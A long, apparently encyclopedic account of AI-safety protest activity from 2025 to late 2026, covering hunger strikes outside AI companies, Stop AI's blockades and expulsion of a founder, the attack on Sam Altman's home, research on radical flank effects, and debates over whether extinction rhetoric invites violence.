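Another commenter had made a blunter objection to Trazzi in person before he began. The commenter argued that DeepMind could ignore Trazzi if he was not willing to die, and should still ignore him if he did die. His death would make the world worse, because he could contribute more alive. The commenter did not expect Trazzi to seriously harm himself, but thought this made his threat empty. Because Sheremet had set a time limit, his threat was just as empty.

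This held up well as a prediction about the companies, since neither gave in and all three men eventually ended their fasts. It fits Reichstadter less well, because he set no limit in advance and would have settled for a meeting, and even an empty threat might have been enough to get him one.

Trazzi's answer was that if he went on hunger strike, other people might too. He was partly right. Sheremet joined him, and Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* also mentions hunger strikers in India, though it does not say who or what prompted them. A critic thought that recruiting others did not solve the problem, because new strikers who were unwilling to die would be making the same empty threat, and any who were willing would have followed Trazzi into more danger than he would accept himself. On the EA Forum, one reader had reported the post about Reichstadter's fast to the moderators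 because publicity might encourage others to copy him. Trazzi did follow Reichstadter's example, and he regarded that as a success.

The dilemma is strongest if a hunger strike can work only by threatening death. But a strike can also show that the striker is sincere, which doesn't require him to be willing to die. Some people suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, and it is harder to suspect this of a man who has nothing to sell and has not eaten for a week. However, his hunger is evidence only of his sincerity, and he could still be wrong, so an onlooker still needs the argument that Samin found missing.

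Trazzi also wanted to pressure companies, as well as attract attention. He told Transformer that a brief PauseAI protest he had attended was no way to do this, and that the way to do it was by "coming every day, by actually being annoying". A protester who isn't fasting can do that for months without risking his life. Trazzi's fast lasted about a week, so it was poorly suited to this part of his plan.

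The reported conversations with DeepMind staff did change the mind of one commenter, who used "not-totally-hostile" attention as a rough measure of success and thought the conversations had already done more good than expected. The commenter also thought a reply from any one chief executive would make the silent ones look worse. Samin offered to bet against that. He thought attention was a bad goal, because crackpots get it too. He also asked whether DeepMind's sympathetic researchers, some of them gloomier than Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on extinction from AI, would change anything they were doing. That is a hard question for anyone relying on staff sympathy, because these employees already believed the argument and had stayed in their jobs.

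### PauseAI and better-known voices

Before the blockades, PauseAI's leaders had refused to allow Kirchner and Reichstadter to take illegal actions, including chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors, according to a later PauseAI US statement reproduced in the forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Elmore was also critical of the companies. She had accused effective altruists of protecting the AI labs, and she believed that a protest movement could do good by changing what the public considers reasonable, even if it never won a full pause. She objected to Stop AI's lawbreaking and its disruptive stunts. Her objection to lawbreaking does not apply to a lawful hunger strike, and PauseAI's rules did not forbid fasting.

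Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, opposed building any mass movement around AI safety, arguing that a popular campaign exposes reasonable organisations "to association with perceived crackpot protesters". Stop AI made the association more awkward by attacking those organisations too. Transformer reported that in February 2025 a Stop AI protester climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called Neil Buddy Shah, chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a murderer. Stop AI also criticised Yudkowsky on social media, although he campaigns against the race to build AGI. One of the group's most prominent supporters, the writer Émile Torres, is a leading critic of the AI safety community.

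In an interview on the sixteenth day of his fast, Reichstadter was asked why Yudkowsky was not on hunger strike. He replied, "People can find many different reasons not to do things," according to *Day 16 Hunger Strike*. He seems to have thought the difference between them was courage. His reply doesn't show what Yudkowsky thought of the fasts, and a person can agree that AI may kill everyone without believing that fasting will help.

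### Evidence on radical flanks

The danger Leicht described is one form of what social movement researchers call the radical flank effect, the effect, good or bad, that a movement's more extreme members have on public support for its moderates. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a protest research group, told Transformer that radicals can draw attention to an issue and help everyone working on it, or can tarnish the whole movement, particularly if they turn violent. Her example of a good effect was Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the roadblocks and Insulate Britain said it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with drawing more attention to insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes.

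One case cannot show what would have happened without the roadblocks, so experiments are more useful. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in all, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and, in some versions, about a radical group in the same movement. They supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates looked less extreme, but a radical agenda did not have this effect.

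The radicals themselves may still lose support. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reported six experiments in which people gave less support to movements that used tactics such as blocking highways, partly because they identified less with the protesters.

Polling from Britain suggests that radical protests can increase support for moderate groups outside the laboratory too. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) reports on surveys of about 1,400 people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity, rose from about 50% to 53%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of the charity. The change is small,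 and a United Nations climate summit took place in the same month, so the protests may not have caused all of it.

These findings apply better to the blockades than to the fasts. A hunger strike harms only the striker, so it should anger fewer people than a blocked road, but it should also do less to make PauseAI look moderate by comparison. PauseAI benefits from that comparison only if people can tell it apart from Stop AI. Friends of the Earth and Just Stop Oil have quite different names, while Goldman had to explain to readers in 2026 that PauseAI and Stop AI were separate organisations. A reader who confuses them will blame PauseAI for Stop AI's blockades.

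The studies also measured the general public's opinions, whereas Reichstadter and Trazzi were appealing largely to people inside the companies. An engineer who walks past a hunger striker every morning might feel guilty or might resent the accusation, and we can't tell which from a survey about motorway protests. One commenter in the 2025 threads, who had reviewed the research on large nonviolent protests, was about 90% confident that they work but very uncertain whether hunger strikes do. The commenter also thought many effective altruists were too quick to conclude that hunger strikes are useless.

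## The dispute over nonviolence and the protests that followed, November 2025 to December 2026

In November 2025 Stop AI expelled Sam Kirchner, one of its two founders, after he allegedly hit another member and gave up on nonviolence. He disappeared, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, and critics said that talk of imminent extinction had led to this. The argument sharpened in April 2026, when police arrested a man over an attack on Sam Altman's home and he turned out to have posted on both PauseAI's and Stop AI's forums. The protests continued, and in late November a new hunger strike began outside Anthropic.

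### Kirchner's expulsion and the lockdown at OpenAI

The quarrel began at a planning meeting on Sunday 16 November 2025, over the wording of messages for a demonstration. Matthew Hall, whom Stop AI had elected leader less than three weeks earlier, wanted a more hopeful tone than Kirchner did. Hall said Kirchner confronted him that evening, demanded access to the group's money, and punched him several times in the head when he refused. The next morning, by Hall's account, Kirchner was apologetic but said "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Reporters could not reach Kirchner for comment.

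Members called the police that Monday to say they were worried about what Kirchner might do, but nothing came of the call. Early on Friday 21 November he posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. When he missed that day's court hearing over the OpenAI blockades, members went to his home in West Oakland and found it unlocked, with his laptop and phone still there. They called the police again and warned the security teams of the main American AI companies.

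Goldman reports that callers told police Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside, to take off their badges when they left the building, and to avoid wearing clothes with the company's logo. Its security team added that there was no sign of an active threat.

Stop AI said in a statement the next day that Kirchner had "betrayed our core values" and that it had expelled him. The group knew of no specific threat and did not believe he had a weapon. City Journal, a conservative magazine, wrote that Kirchner had wanted to buy a weapon with the group's money, but Stop AI had mentioned only that he demanded money and that Hall feared he might use it to get a weapon. City Journal also credited the group with alerting the police, which is fair, since Stop AI's members reported one of their own founders twice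 within a week.

Nobody has reported finding Kirchner. Kaufmyn thought Kirchner had probably gone camping, because he had taken his bicycle. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, and RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) described him as at large in May. There is no report that he harmed anyone at OpenAI.

In April 2026 Stop AI said it had removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025. This is compatible with Morgan's account, in which Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes. But the break with Reichstadter was only partial. The group's press release for the November hearing still listed him among the "Stop AI defendants", and he has since appeared at protests alongside its members.

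### Whether talk of extinction invites violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who had criticised Stop AI for more than a year, objected to its language in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. She quoted Kirchner telling a podcast in October 2024 that a criminal record doesn't matter "if we're going to be dead here pretty soon". She also reproduced a September 2024 post in which Reichstadter wrote that if people treated AGI developers with precautions proportional to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". In her view, constant talk of imminent doom can radicalise vulnerable people even if nobody calls for violence. City Journal argued similarly that Stop AI's message supplied a moral rationale to a disaffected young man already fixated on violence.

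The criticism is plausible. Worry about what a conviction would do to the rest of their lives helps deter most people who might break the law for a cause, and someone who expects the world to end within three years has less to lose. But the same expectation led other members of Stop AI to sit down in front of a door and wait for the police. The argument also depends heavily on people being certain of extinction and expecting it soon. It applies much better to Stop AI, which claimed a more than 99% chance of extinction, than to a researcher who estimates 10% over several decades, and the critics did not always separate the two.

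AI safety writers mostly answered that the belief does not justify violence because violence would not work. Yudkowsky made this argument at length in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argued that superintelligence built anywhere would kill people everywhere, so only a ban covering every country can help. If Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, its owners would replace him. If one company failed, its competitors would buy the chips it no longer needed. No single researcher is essential either, because someone else would make the same discovery a few months later. He concluded that stopping 5% of AI research would delay extinction slightly but not prevent it.

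Yudkowsky wants the ban backed by force, up to an airstrike on a data centre that defies an international treaty. He distinguishes this from a private attack because people can learn what a law forbids and avoid its penalties, but they can't predict what an individual with a petrol bomb will do. Critics often ignore this distinction when they quote him, though it may not do much to restrain a reader who already thinks governments have failed.

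A forum post, *If you really believed X, you would do violence about it*, lists the premises missing from the critics' inference. Believing in extinction would favour violence only if the attacker could reach people who mattered, if harming them would prevent or meaningfully delay the outcome, and if the backlash did not make matters worse. The post is right that the belief alone establishes none of these conditions, but they are practical judgements, and a desperate person can get them wrong. Reichstadter had said in 2025 that the decisive breakthrough might be in the mind of a single engineer. He drew a peaceful conclusion from this, but anyone who agrees with him about the engineer has rejected the premise that Yudkowsky's argument mainly depends on, whereas a moral rule against hurting people does not depend on it.

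*You can't trust violence*, a LessWrong post by an advocate who had phoned AI companies to warn them about Kirchner, argues mainly that attacks would backfire by discrediting the movement, giving governments a reason to crack down on dissent, and pushing AI into the hands of security agencies, where public oversight and international cooperation would be harder. It cites Chenoweth's research on nonviolence, as Stop AI's members did, but notes that the research covered campaigns for independence or regime change, which are quite different from a campaign for one policy.

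The same post suggests that movements usually turn violent in response to violent oppression, and seldom because of ideology alone. It gives a counterexample, the bombing of American abortion clinics by people who believed they were preventing murder. That closely resembles the case in dispute, since Stop AI also accused a company of attempted murder. A commenter objected to the post's claim that unacceptable risk from AI is "simply a fact", pointing out that people with dangerous ideologies also consider their core beliefs to be facts.

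Yudkowsky's argument also applies to peaceful protests. If impeding one company changes nothing, a blockade that kept OpenAI's staff at home for a month would change nothing directly, and neither would Anthropic stopping alone, as Reichstadter had demanded. Such protests would have to work by influencing governments or the public.

### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old student from Texas, who had allegedly also gone to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and arson. According to the federal complaint, he was carrying an anti-AI document with a section on "our impending extinction". He pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers said an "acute mental-health crisis", not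 a desire to harm, appeared to have driven his actions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026).

His known links to the two protest groups were slight. He had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said none of the messages explicitly called for violence. Elmore told Goldman that her American organisation organises in separate channels, and that he had never taken further steps to volunteer or held any official role.

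Stop AI said he had joined its public forum some months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped using the forum. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Much of this account comes from the groups, which had reason to minimise the connection, but nobody has produced evidence that either group encouraged him or knew of a plan.

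Critics blamed the protest movement regardless of whether he was a member. Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that there had been warning signs all along, including the lockdown at OpenAI, and asked how long the people "fueling AI panic" expected to avoid responsibility for the consequences. RealClearMarkets wrote that the apocalyptic framing might now be dangerous in itself. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups. He warned that ignoring their concerns breeds resentment, as it had with the Luddites, the English textile workers who turned to breaking machines in the nineteenth century.

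Valerie Sizemore, by then one of five people leading Stop AI, argued that peaceful organising mattered more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do". That might be true of some recruits, but it apparently did not work for a man who left the forum as soon as he learned its rule. The two cases are too few to settle whether such groups restrain more people than they alarm. In both, the groups refused to tolerate violence when it came up.

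### Davos and the march for a conditional pause

During this dispute, Trazzi's demand of September 2025 was received more favorably than his fast had been. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said a somewhat slower pace would help society get AI right, though it would require coordination. Amodei said he would also prefer more time, but that companies could not simply slow down while their countries' rivals were building the same technology at a similar speed. Asked in an interview there whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, Hassabis said he thought so.

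Hassabis's answer resembled the conditional promise Trazzi had asked him for. But he was answering a hypothetical question about what he would favour, and he made no commitment on behalf of DeepMind. His condition was also harder to meet than Trazzi's, because it included governments.

In March 2026 Trazzi's new campaign, Stop the AI Race, led a march in San Francisco past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, calling on the companies' leaders to make the conditional promise. Stop AI took part, according to Goldman, although its own aim was a permanent ban. The route suited Trazzi's theory that each promise would make the next easier, since after Davos the other chief executives had a remark by Hassabis to respond to. None of them made the promise because of the march.

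### Coxon's resignation and the calls to leave

On 9 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. He said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *Former Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears* (Overton, 2026) quotes his warning that people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post went viral. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that public attention to AI risk surged over the following days and that the heads of frontier AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown.

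Reichstadter had told Anthropic's employees to make sure society knew the danger, and Coxon did roughly what he had hoped for. There is no evidence that Reichstadter or any other protester influenced him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, shared Coxon's fear but stayed at the company. He personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk.

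On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The hunger strikers of 2025 had not gone as far as urging employees to quit in their opening statements, but protesters with other grievances had. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a demonstration outside OpenAI over a military contract, where people chanted "Quit your job!" and chalked it on the street.

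Researchers often reply that someone else would take their place, and Yudkowsky agrees. If so, a resignation does little to slow a company down and removes a person who might have argued for caution inside it. Coxon's case suggests that a resignation can still serve as testimony. A departing employee gives up a salary and knows the company from within, so outsiders find him harder to dismiss than a protester who never worked there.

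By October the companies themselves were suggesting that developers coordinate to slow AI progress, which Amodei called pacing the frontier. Some commentators took this for a ploy to raise share prices or to get rules that would shut out smaller competitors. The blogger Scott Alexander disagreed in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), pointing out that the same leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and that experts with no ties to the companies were just as worried. But even a company that sincerely calls for coordination can continue until the coordination happens, and the conditional pause was meant to go one step further.

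### Protests at City Hall and Anthropic

Reichstadter fasted again that September, this time at San Francisco City Hall, and appealed to public officials. Kaufmyn had announced a similar change of target after her conviction in June. The change made sense because the companies had stayed silent in 2025, and because Hassabis and Amodei themselves thought they could not slow down without agreement from others.

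Protesters returned to Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day the company went public. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest initial public offering ever, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. The day before, the Center for AI Safety had published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", which more than 1,000 people signed, including Nobel laureates. More than 100 people demonstrated outside the headquarters on Howard Street. Police arrested at least four for blocking the front doors, including Reichstadter, according to Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*. The blockade took place on a working day, unlike the chaining of OpenAI's doors in February 2025, but police soon cleared it.

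Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike at the same building four days later. Reporters disagreed about the start date. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) and *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (TechSpot, 2026) both imply a start around 25 November. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, counted from Callender's first daily post on 23 November, which fits the sign beside him on 30 November that read "Hunger strike day 8". Several people skipped Thanksgiving dinner in solidarity with him.

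Callender said he would end the fast if any one of eight conditions was met. For example, Anthropic could stop working on recursive self-improvement, stop training and developing AI altogether, spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, or warn its users that AI might kill everyone.

The first three conditions would end or cripple the business that investors had just valued at $1.5 trillion. A warning to users would need little more than a message on a screen, and Anthropic's leaders already say in public that advanced AI could be catastrophic. By accepting any one condition, Callender gave the company an easy way to end the hunger strike, much as Reichstadter had when he offered to settle for a meeting. Still, sending the warning might lose customers and encourage another hunger strike.

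He also said he had spoken to several Anthropic employees and found them sympathetic, according to InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relays other outlets' reporting. This evidence is no stronger than the similar evidence Trazzi offered from London.

Callender told reporters it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for more than 40 days, and said he might take his protest to OpenAI next. A fast that long can kill, so the charge of making an empty threat, which Trazzi faced in 2025, may not apply to him. But the objection that a death would only make things worse is stronger in his case.

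Other advocates have been slow to follow him. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) described a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. Timidity may explain some of that gap, but an advocate who expects a treaty to address the danger, as Yudkowsky does, can consider it urgent and still have reason to spend the time on legislators instead. When Pho's article appeared on 2 December, Callender was on his tenth day without food and Anthropic had met none of his conditions.
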